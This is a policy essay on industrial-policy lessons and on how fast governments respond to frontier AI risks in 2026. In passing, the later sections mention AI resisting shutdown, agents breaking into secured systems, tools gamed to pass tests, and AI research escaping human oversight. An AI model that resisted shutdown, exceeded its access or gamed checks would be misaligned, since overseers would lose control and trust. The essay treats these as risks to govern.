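South Korea began its industrial drive because it feared for its security. In 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would no longer give its Asian allies direct military support. South Korea had no arms industry, while North Korea had spent the 1960s building up its own. President Park Chung-hee's government chose six industries, including steel, shipbuilding and electronics. Foreign lenders were sceptical, and the World Bank had decided in 1969 that the country had no comparative advantage in making steel.

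The Korean government's main tool was credit. About half of all lending was in subsidised "policy loans", with interest rates about 5 percentage points below normal. Lane (2025), in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, compared the chosen industries with other manufacturers before and after 1973. Output grew over 100% more in the chosen industries than in the others, and labour productivity was more than 15% higher. Industries that bought their products also grew. Some of the improvement in exports appeared only after the drive ended in 1979, so an evaluation in 1978 would have missed it.

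Lane's study is the best evidence on any of the six programmes, because he had a reasonable comparison group and checked his results against the same industries abroad. It doesn't show that the drive was worth the money, since Lane did not measure its costs or its effect on the whole economy. He thinks success probably depended on capable officials with the right political incentives. A study of steel policies in many countries, which Juhász and colleagues cite, found that exporters that used steel did worse in developing countries, the opposite of the Korean result.

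China's goal for chips was easier to check. In 2015 the government set out to meet 40% of the country's demand with domestic production by 2020 and 70% by 2025. The research firm IC Insights estimated that factories in China supplied about 16% in 2020, and Chinese-owned companies only about 6%. A company in Wuhan that planned a 128 billion yuan factory with local government support collapsed without producing any chips. Tsinghua Unigroup, a large state-backed chip group, defaulted on its bonds in 2020. In 2022 investigators detained the head of the Big Fund on suspicion of corruption.

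Yet by 2023 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was producing a fairly advanced processor for a Huawei phone, and Chinese memory makers had become serious competitors. The money probably helped, but American export controls also gave Chinese companies a strong reason to buy at home, and nobody has convincingly separated the two effects. Success also depends on the government's aim, and a fund that missed its market target by a wide margin may still have done enough if the government mainly wants chips for its army.

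#### The Fifth Generation and SEMATECH

In 1982 Japan's industry ministry brought engineers from the country's main computer companies into a new institute in Tokyo to build machines that could work through many chains of logical rules at once. The engineers expected these machines to become the basis of AI. The institute built working prototypes, but few customers wanted them. Ordinary processors were improving so quickly that a standard workstation could soon do much of the same work for less money. The ministry closed the main project on schedule and gave the software away.

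The project failed commercially, although it trained a generation of researchers, whose later work is hard to value. It also alarmed other governments, so fear of a rival's AI project led to public spending long before the present race. The United States started a military computing programme that eventually cost about $1 billion, and Britain started the Alvey programme.

Another Japanese project had a better reputation. In the late 1970s the government and several companies worked together on very dense chips. Many people in Japan and the United States believed that this had helped Japanese chipmakers catch up, though some historians disagree. In 1987 fourteen American companies copied the idea and founded SEMATECH. The Defense Department paid half of SEMATECH's $200 million annual budget, according to *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003).

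*High Tech R&D Subsidies*, by Irwin and Klenow, tested two explanations of what the consortium did. If it committed members to research they would otherwise have neglected because competitors would benefit too, they should have spent more on research. If it let them share work that each would otherwise have done separately, they should have spent less. Irwin and Klenow found a small fall in research spending relative to sales and concluded that sharing was the better explanation. They thought this gave the government no reason to pay, since companies that save money by cooperating can pay for it themselves.

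Flamm and Wang accept neither step. Companies that plan research together may spend less even on work that benefits others, if that benefit is small enough, so lower spending doesn't show which explanation is right. They also cite a share-price study in which companies outside the consortium seemed to gain a little from its technical announcements. After federal money ended in 1996, the members paid more than they had before, which suggests that they found SEMATECH useful but also supports Irwin and Klenow's doubts about the subsidy. American chipmakers recovered in the 1990s, but nobody has established how much SEMATECH contributed.

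#### Buying vaccines before anyone knew they worked

A company normally tests a vaccine, waits for the results and then pays for large-scale production. If the trial takes six months and production takes another five, the first large deliveries come after eleven months. Operation Warp Speed, which the American government announced in May 2020, paid companies to run trials and production at the same time. In this example, that could cut the wait to six months, but the doses would be worthless if the vaccine failed.

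The government therefore backed six vaccines. Suppose that each had a one-in-three chance of working and that producing each in advance cost $2 billion:

chance that at least one works = 1 − (2/3)<sup>6</sup> ≈ 91%

A single vaccine would have a 33% chance of success. On average, four of the six would fail and waste $8 billion, a small amount compared with the cost of five more months of a pandemic. The chance that at least one succeeds would be lower if all six shared a weakness, so officials chose two vaccines from each of three technologies.

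The contracts shared the risk in different ways. Pfizer took no American government money for development, but it got an *advance purchase commitment*, a promise to buy a product if it meets agreed conditions. The government would pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only if regulators authorised the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it. A conditional order costs the state nothing if the product fails, but the company has to fund development itself. Moderna got money for development as well as an order. Britain's Vaccine Taskforce also spread its orders, and by December 2020 it had contracts for up to 267 million doses of five vaccines. It would have to pay more than £900 million even if they all failed.

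American regulators authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December 2020, less than seven months after the announcement. The government received its first doses before its January 2021 target, but companies had released only about 64 million of the 300 million it wanted by the end of that month. There is no comparison case without the programme, and Pfizer might have finished its trial just as quickly without an American order. Both countries also benefited from decades of public research on coronaviruses and on the technology behind the two fastest vaccines. The programme's clearest contribution was starting production before the trials ended.

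### The CHIPS Act so far

By mid-July 2026 the Commerce Department had awarded about $31.7 billion under the CHIPS Act to 24 companies for 49 projects, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026). President Biden signed the law in August 2022, and the first final award came 25 months later, after the department had set up an office, consulted industry, written a strategy and reviewed applications, according to an earlier GAO report. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) shows that 18 of the first 19 companies got their final awards between 15 November 2024 and 17 January 2025, just before a new president took office.

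The CHIPS Act was meant to speed up factory construction, but it may also have delayed some of it. Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC postponed factories while they waited for their awards, and TSMC gave uncertainty about the money as one reason. A shortage of skilled workers to install equipment also delayed TSMC's work in Arizona, and Micron's project in New York was delayed by an environmental review, required because the project would fill in more than 200 acres of wetland.

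The original contracts had a sensible design. A company gets paid when it finishes an agreed stage of the work, such as installing equipment. If it misses the final deadline for a stage, it loses that payment, and if it doesn't finish the whole project in time, the government can ask for earlier payments back. By April 2026, 11 companies other than Intel had completed 24 stages, about half of them by the expected date and all by the final deadline.

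Intel is the exception, and it has received about 60% of the $13.1 billion paid out by April. When the government took its stake in Intel, it removed the remaining stages from the company's contract. Intel's six projects would instead count as complete once it had spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs. It had already spent that much, so the projects are officially complete. But Intel doesn't expect to open its Ohio factory until 2030, four years late, and said in 2025 that it might cancel the factory if it couldn't find more customers.

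Nobody knows how many of the factories would have been built without subsidies. The commerce secretary said in 2025 that awards should cover 4% or less of a project's cost, and TSMC and Micron got below that level by promising to invest more. Smaller awards look like a better deal for taxpayers, but a 4% grant is less likely to have determined a company's choice of site than Samsung's 12.8% grant. The 35% tax credit probably had more influence than either.

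Timing makes the effect even harder to measure. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2026 working paper that found chip companies were hiring in expectation of subsidies as early as June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier bill. A study that compared employment before and after August 2022 would therefore include some of the law's effect in its baseline. Some effects also can't be measured yet, because the last project isn't due to finish until 2033.

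The research programme has gone badly. The Commerce Department awarded $7.4 billion to Natcast, a non-profit, to run a national chip research centre. It cancelled the award in August 2025 because it had concluded, after consulting the Justice Department, that Natcast's creation broke federal law. Natcast, which had signed up 200 members, dismissed its entire staff. GAO found that the department lost at least two years of planning and $64.1 million by changing its approach. In all, the department cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion out of the $11 billion for research. MeriTalk's *Watchdog Urges Stronger Fraud Controls for CHIPS Program* reports that the department also had no documented way of checking whether its fraud controls still worked.

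### What separated success from failure?

Six famous programmes are too few to prove a general rule, and they may be famous because they were unusual. Still, they make some explanations more plausible than others.

A goal is most useful if it measures something that people outside the programme want. A measurable goal helped Operation Warp Speed, because everyone could tell whether people were getting vaccinated. China's 40% target was just as measurable, but China missed it by a long way. The Fifth Generation engineers measured progress in logical steps per second and built machines that were very fast by that standard, but few customers needed one.

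Competition worked best when someone independent chose the winner. Korean exporters had to satisfy foreign customers who didn't care about the ministry's plans, and the vaccine makers had to satisfy a drug regulator. Chinese cities also competed to attract chip factories, but the winners were often chosen by officials who wanted a factory in their own city. SEMATECH's members cooperated on common problems and competed in other areas, so competition isn't necessary at every stage.

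Governments also need to be able to stop supporting failing projects. Juhász and colleagues think that officials don't have to pick winners reliably if they can "let losers go". The American government backed the solar company Solyndra long after its prospects had become hopeless, but similar help kept Tesla alive. In Chile, four of one development foundation's successes, including the salmon industry, reportedly paid for all its other ventures. A portfolio like this needs targets, close monitoring and a way to end support. Ending support can also be wasteful, as in the Natcast case, where the department cancelled the centre for reasons other than a missed target and had no detailed plan for replacing it.

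Taking shares in a company may make it harder for a government to stop supporting it. A government that has lent money to a failing company can refuse to lend more, but one that owns a tenth of the company will lose some of its own wealth by refusing, and newspapers will report the size of the loss.

Technical staff seem to help, but they don't guarantee success. A former head of vaccines at the drug company GSK was the chief adviser to Warp Speed, and an experienced biotechnology investor led the British taskforce. Both could judge a company's claims for themselves. Japan's institute also had excellent engineers, but they committed to one kind of computer before anyone knew what would work.

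Purchase commitments guarantee demand, which grants do not. Intel had billions of dollars in public money for its factories but too few customers to justify one in Ohio. In the early 1960s, American missile and space programmes bought most of the first integrated circuits, which gave manufacturers the orders they needed to bring down costs. But guaranteed customers can also reduce a supplier's incentive to improve, which is a risk of Beijing's policy of reserving state-funded data centres for Chinese chips.

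### Which lessons apply to AI?

Private companies already spend far more on AI than any of these programmes cost. At the rate they plan for 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would together spend the Warp Speed budget in nine days and the CHIPS Act's $39 billion in about 20 days. Their plans are equivalent to more than 2% of American national income, compared with about 0.7% for NASA's budget at the height of the race to the moon, although some of the companies' money will go abroad.

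The main argument for subsidising research is that companies do too little of it. That argument is weak for frontier models because, although spillovers from AI research may well be large, companies are already paying for it in the hope of enormous profits. If a government gave these companies $10 billion and they spent only $2 billion more on data centres than they would have anyway, taxpayers would pay $5 for each extra dollar of investment.

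South Korea's experience is more relevant to countries trying to catch up. In 1973 it was entering industries that others had already mastered, and it could use Japan's example to decide which ones to choose. A country that wants to supply AI for factories is in a similar position. But steelmaking changed slowly enough for Korean firms to learn it over several years. At the rate AI methods have been improving, by the time a programme as slow as the CHIPS Act made its first award, a developer could match a model from the programme's start with about a ninth of the compute. An official who chose a particular model design at the start would risk repeating the mistake of the Fifth Generation project.

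Frontier AI also lacks the clear definition of success that COVID-19 vaccines had. American regulators had announced that a vaccine should prevent disease, or make it less severe, in at least half of the people who took it. There is no agreed test for AGI, so a government that promised to buy it could spend years arguing about whether a system qualified. A general-purpose model can also be excellent at programming and poor at reading X-rays, and a single target would not capture that difference.

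The biggest difference between AI and vaccines is that developing AI faster may be dangerous. Another month without a vaccine meant more deaths, so speed was almost entirely good. An AI laboratory that moves faster may release useful products sooner, but it may also have less time to find out whether its systems are safe, and other people would bear much of the harm. Economists usually recommend subsidies for activities that help others and taxes or rules for activities that harm them. Training bigger models could both help and harm others, and officials deciding whether to subsidize it can't yet say which effect is larger.

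Work on security and testing has a stronger claim to public money. If one laboratory finds a better way to prevent model theft or test for dangerous abilities, everyone benefits, including people who never use its products. The laboratories could share the cost through a consortium like SEMATECH, agreeing on common methods while still competing on products. If Irwin and Klenow are right, the companies might pay for much of this work themselves because it saves them money. The government could then concentrate on bringing them together, ensuring that competition law allows them to cooperate, and funding research that no member wants to publish because it reveals weaknesses in their models.

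Electricity is a clearer case of coordination failure. A power company hesitates to build a line for a data centre that may never open, and investors hesitate to fund the data centre without assured power. A government could ask both to commit together, and could guarantee part of the loss if either withdraws. New lines and power stations last for decades and can serve homes and factories if AI demand is lower than expected. But the guarantee should leave most of that risk with the data centre's owner, or ordinary customers may have to pay for an empty site's connection.

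Advance purchases could help with public-interest uses that laboratories neglect because the customers have little money. For example, a government could offer $100 million for a tool that repairs security flaws in old hospital software. Independent testers would try each company's tool on the same hidden set of flaws, and the government would pay only for tools that fixed at least 90% of them without breaking anything else. The offer could last two years and leave companies free to use any model, so officials wouldn't have to guess which technology will be best. The government would need enough skilled testers to notice if a company had trained its tool to pass the test without making hospitals safer.

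## Are governments responding too late?

Even a good measure is of little use if it takes effect after the harm it was meant to prevent. Governments' responses to AI can be slow, as people often complain, without being too late. For example, a sea wall that takes ten years to build is finished in time if no flood comes for eleven years.

### What counts as late?

Policy lag, which starts with a change in the world, has four parts.

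1. *Recognition* is the time until officials know about the change.
2. *Decision* is the time they then take to choose a response.
3. *Implementation* is the time they need to hire, buy, write rules and do whatever else must happen before the measure starts.
4. *Effect* is the time between the start of the measure and the protection it gives.

A response is late if these periods add up to more than the time available. That time starts with the same change and ends when the harm occurs or the government can no longer act.

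recognition + decision + implementation + effect > time available

Suppose a company announces a closed model that can take over a typical hospital's computer network. An open-weight model with the same ability follows 26 weeks later, and then any criminal can download it. Officials understand the danger after 2 weeks, take 8 weeks to decide to pay for repairs, and need 9 weeks to hire engineers and write instructions. The hospitals then take 16 weeks to make the repairs.

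2 + 8 + 9 + 16 = 35 weeks

The repairs are finished nine weeks too late, although hospitals that install them early may still escape. These numbers are invented, but two are based on events in 2026. The White House signed its June order on frontier models eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, and the order gave officials about nine more weeks to design the testing framework.

The government could make up the nine weeks by working faster or by delaying the harm. Anthropic itself delayed the harm in April by limiting Mythos to about 40 technology companies, according to Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warn CEOs of cyber risks posed by Anthropic's AI model* (2026). Phil Aroneanu, whose group Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development, would go much further. He argues in Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that a pause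 would give Congress time to write good laws. But a pause gains little time if foreign laboratories are close behind and keep working, and the extra time doesn't help if Congress doesn't use it.

Officials can recognise a danger immediately and still act slowly. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos, the treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve warned the heads of large banks about the model. The Fed itself had no access to it for at least three months, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), while other institutions used that time to start repairing their software.

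### How much changes while a government waits?

The evaluation organisation METR has a widely used measure of the pace of AI progress. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then estimates the model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model may need only minutes.

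The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. More recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months, including one in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) and one from the UK AI Security Institute, which used a stricter version of the measure. For a given delay:

growth in task length = 2<sup>delay ÷ doubling time</sup>

American agencies start budgeting about 18 months before they can spend the money. That is 4.5 doublings at the faster rate and about 2.6 at the slower one.

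| Delay | Growth if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days, to design the testing framework | 1.4-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 120 days, for the Super Intelligence Force's report | 2-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 18 months, for a budget | 23-fold | 6-fold |
| 25 months, to the first final CHIPS Act award | 76-fold | 12-fold |

An agency that budgeted for models capable of one-hour tasks would receive the money when models could do tasks of about 6 hours, or about 23. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, which includes the second figure. An early version of Mythos had already reached at least 16 hours by spring 2026, so this measure can't reliably show whether the trend has continued.

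The calculation illustrates how fast the technology moves, but it doesn't measure anything about government. A law that makes companies report break-ins doesn't become 23 times worse when models improve, and it may become more useful. A contract for one named model, however, does go out of date quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, counted 17 changes of leading model between February 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. At that rate, the leading model would change about 11 times during an 18-month budget cycle. A new leader may be only slightly better than the old one, so an agency doesn't need to switch every time, but it should be able to switch without holding a new competition for the contract.

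### The American response in 2026

This table follows the federal government's main steps on frontier models. It leaves out chip controls, which mostly address competition with China.

| Date | Step | Days since previous step | Days since 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview; officials warn the banks | – | 0 |
| 21 May | President Trump calls off the signing of an order on frontier models | 44 | 44 |
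| 2 June | He signs a revised order | 12 | 56 |
| 5 June | He issues NSPM-11, on AI in national security | 3 | 59 |
| 10 June | CISA tells civilian agencies how to decide which software flaws to repair first | 5 | 64 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department puts export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 2 | 66 |
| 26 June | It lets some American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again | 14 | 80 |
| 30 June | It lifts the controls | 4 | 84 |
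| 1 August | Deadline for the testing framework, which the White House says it met | 32 | 116 |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a voluntary accord | 59 | 175 |
| 4 October | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | 5 | 180 |
| 5 November | The Justice Department publicly launches its own AI task force | 32 | 212 |
| 3 December | Officials and the companies set dates for carrying out the accord | 28 | 240 |

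Disagreement caused much of the delay in spring. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks each spoke to Trump in the hours before he called off the May signing, according to press reports summarised in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026). The intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department were also arguing over who would control model testing. The postponement lasted only 12 days, but the final order was weaker than the draft.

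The government was also partly restoring a policy it had revoked. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026) points out that the planned review resembled part of President Biden's 2023 order. Trump signed the voluntary version more than 16 months after he revoked Biden's order.

CISA acted only eight days after the June order because it already had the legal power and the staff to issue directives. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* (2026), and the Commerce Department imposed export controls just three days later. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. Zimmermann's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos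 to companies after block* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary allowed a partial return two weeks later because he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place". The department could move quickly because it already had the power to act, but without published criteria outsiders couldn't judge whether it had been right to impose the controls or to lift them.

Most of the steps since August have created groups or set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, under the December arrangement, the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and will aim to have a board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027. If they meet the December deadline, the auditors will be in place 268 days after the Mythos announcement but will still have to carry out their first audits.

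Congress is further behind. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in September that its chance to act before the midterm elections had essentially gone. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will expire and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts only 56 Democratic seats in the Senate, four fewer than they need to overcome a filibuster and eleven fewer than they need to override a veto. They would need Republican votes, and the Associated Press found no clear agreement on which proposals could become law.

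Counting from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 gives a rough comparison with other governments. China's interim rules on generative AI took effect after eight and a half months, and Britain opened its testing institute after about eleven. The European Commission could not enforce rules for general-purpose models until 44 months after the launch. But the European rules came with legal powers that American testers still lack, while China's earlier rules did little about hacking.

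### Which options close?

Delay is most harmful when the government can't make up for it later. It may, for example, lose bargaining power. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob expects a few companies to dominate frontier AI, which would weaken the government's negotiating position. The American evidence from 2026 is mixed. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the White House was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A government that can block a laboratory's exports has plenty of power over it, but an agency that only buys its products has much less, as does a foreign government.

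Governments' access to models for testing can become less useful too. Nat Purser, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told the Associated Press that it was getting harder to understand why models do what they do. If developers move to designs whose reasoning people can't read, a government with full legal access may learn less from testing than it could today.

Chip exports are an example of a decision that governments can't put off indefinitely, because officials can cancel a licence before the chips ship but can't retrieve them from a data centre in Shenzhen. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200.

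Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of passing on restricted chips, for months before the case moved to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department put the company on its trade blacklist only on 23 November 2026, 25 days after the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered a former Megaspeed executive a Chinese asset. By then, officials had suspected the company for about a year or more, so most of the delay came after they recognised the possible problem. Blacklisting won't recover any chips the company may have diverted during that time.

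Human control of AI research may be the hardest option to recover. If AI systems design their own successors and people stop following the details, fewer researchers will be able to check the work or take it back over. This could happen gradually, without anyone deciding it. A revised version of the FRONTIER Act would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models, so officials would at least know how much of the research people still direct. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans to go further and prohibit models capable of improving themselves until federal safeguards exist, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

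Many other options will still be available later. The same law firm lists bills that would make data centres pay the full cost of their electricity, let victims of AI hacking sue, and fund retraining for workers. Congress could still pass any of these in 2029, although the delay would hurt people in the meantime. A government short of time should deal first with the options it could lose by waiting.

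### Fast and slow forecasts

How much time is left depends partly on how soon AI becomes far more capable, and forecasters disagree by about two decades.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic (May 2026) | An AI system builds its successor with no human involvement | About 30% likely by 2027, roughly 60% by the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI (September 2026) | An automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
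| Metaculus, a forecasting website (July 2026) | The "first general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute (spring 2026) | Artificial general intelligence | Median of 2047, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Experts, same survey | Artificial general intelligence | Median of 2050, on the same condition |

Part of this gap arises because the forecasts concern different events. The standard in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey is AI that is better than nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and a system could automate AI research years before it met that standard. Clark and OpenAI also have a commercial interest in sounding confident. However, the institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

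Officials don't have to settle this dispute before they act, because some measures are worth taking on either view.

| Measure | If the fast forecasts are right | If the slow ones are right |
|---|---|---|
| Government testers and compulsory incident reports | Essential, and possible within a year or two | Useful for each new model |
| Repairs to hospital and power-grid software | Urgent | Useful against ordinary hackers |
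| A second supplier for essential services | Useful | Useful |
| Emergency powers with an expiry date | Perhaps necessary by 2028 | Cheap if nobody uses them |
| New chip factories | Mostly too late | Useful |
| A halt to frontier development | Might prevent a disaster | Could delay large benefits for years |

The first four make sense even if the fast forecasts are unlikely. Representative Obernolte's figure of $100 million a year for CAISI would be worth paying if it gave the centre a 1% chance each year of preventing a $10 billion loss. A halt is much harder to justify this way, because it could cost trillions of dollars and its benefit depends heavily on the danger being near. People who think the fast forecasts and a loss of control are both likely can still reasonably support a halt.

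### The case against haste

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the basic problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, a government can easily change its course but doesn't know what its effects will be. Later the effects are clear, but so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called the *Collingridge dilemma*. One of his examples was the car. In the early 1900s, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from unsealed roads. By the time traffic and exhaust fumes were the obvious problems, whole cities depended on cars.

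Governments could make the same mistake with AI rules. The June order's threshold covers only hacking, the risk that alarmed officials in April, so agencies may build their tests and routines around the wrong danger.

Governments in a hurry may also lock themselves into the wrong suppliers. Rivalry with China adds to the pressure to move quickly. Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, said that "the risk of not being first is high", as quoted by Financial Express (2026). But officials who fear being late can buy systems they can't oversee.

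Rules written in a crisis have faults too. After the June export controls, Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute thought the administration's priority had become "taking down Anthropic" and worried about the treatment of companies out of political favour, according to the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). The government soon lifted the controls, but Congress can't correct a hasty law as easily.

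AI laws are hard to draft even without a crisis. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, defines superintelligence partly by the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. Existing models arguably speed up AI research already, and OpenAI's agents broke into secured systems when they attacked Hugging Face. Much could therefore depend on how officials test the shutdown criterion, and a badly designed test could lead to a ban on ordinary models or miss a dangerous one. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, so Congress might pass such a bill quickly after a serious accident, with little time to fix its definitions.

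Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. A government can follow this advice before the effects of AI are clear by signing short contracts, giving new rules an expiry date and reviewing thresholds every few months.

### Preparing now and acting later

A government can also prepare a measure in advance and start it only when agreed evidence appears. Officials argue about the evidence, the response and the safeguards while they have time, and later they only have to check whether the conditions have been met.

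In the hospital example, government testers would build a copy of a typical hospital network and let each new model attack it ten times. The trigger would be five complete takeovers without human help. The choice of test matters because in July the strongest closed models passed that threshold on a simulated company network, so a trigger based on that test would already have gone off.

Before the trigger, the government would do the slow administrative work:

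- list the software that hospitals use and the people who can repair it
- sign contracts with repair companies that take effect only if an official activates them
- ask Congress for a reserve of money that agencies can spend only after the trigger
- name one official to make the decision, and rehearse it every year.

Once a model passed the threshold, the testers would publish a short summary and the official would have one week to activate the contracts or explain in writing why not. The measure would end after 180 days unless Congress renewed it.

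| Stage | Without preparation | With preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 2 weeks | 1 week |
| Decision | 8 weeks | 1 week |
| Implementation | 9 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Effect | 16 weeks | 16 weeks |
| Total | 35 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Against the 26 weeks available | 9 weeks late | 6 weeks early |

Preparation costs money even if the trigger is never met, and the threshold may be wrong. Annual reviews would let officials correct the threshold. Secret variations of the network would make the test harder to cheat. The plan would depend on early access to new models.

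Two bills in Congress propose more drastic action. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring. The FRONTIER Act could prevent the first disaster, though "imminent" leaves the secretary a lot of discretion. A shutdown order under the AI Kill Switch Act would be easier to justify but would come only after a disaster had begun.

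Neither power would be much use without preparation. The secretary would need to know which hospitals and power companies used the system and what they would do without it. Vaintrob proposes emergency teams of AI experts who could join the government at short notice. According to Lau and colleagues, a new cross-party AI caucus in the House plans to assess the causes of AI failures for Congress, but it can't issue orders. An emergency power also needs limits, such as written reasons, quick review by a judge and automatic expiry, or a president could use it against a company he dislikes.

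Triggers can't shorten the time a measure needs to take effect, so slow measures have to start before the danger is certain. If the open-weight model arrived after 17 weeks instead of 26, even the prepared government would be three weeks late, because the hospitals would still need 16 weeks to install the repairs.

Encryption is a more extreme case. At the December meeting, the companies and officials repeated the government's view that recent AI discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption, according to CNA. That may well be right. But in 2022 the United States set 2035 as its goal for replacing encryption that future quantum computers could break. If AI ever made another replacement on that scale necessary, a government that waited for an immediate threat could be more than a decade late.
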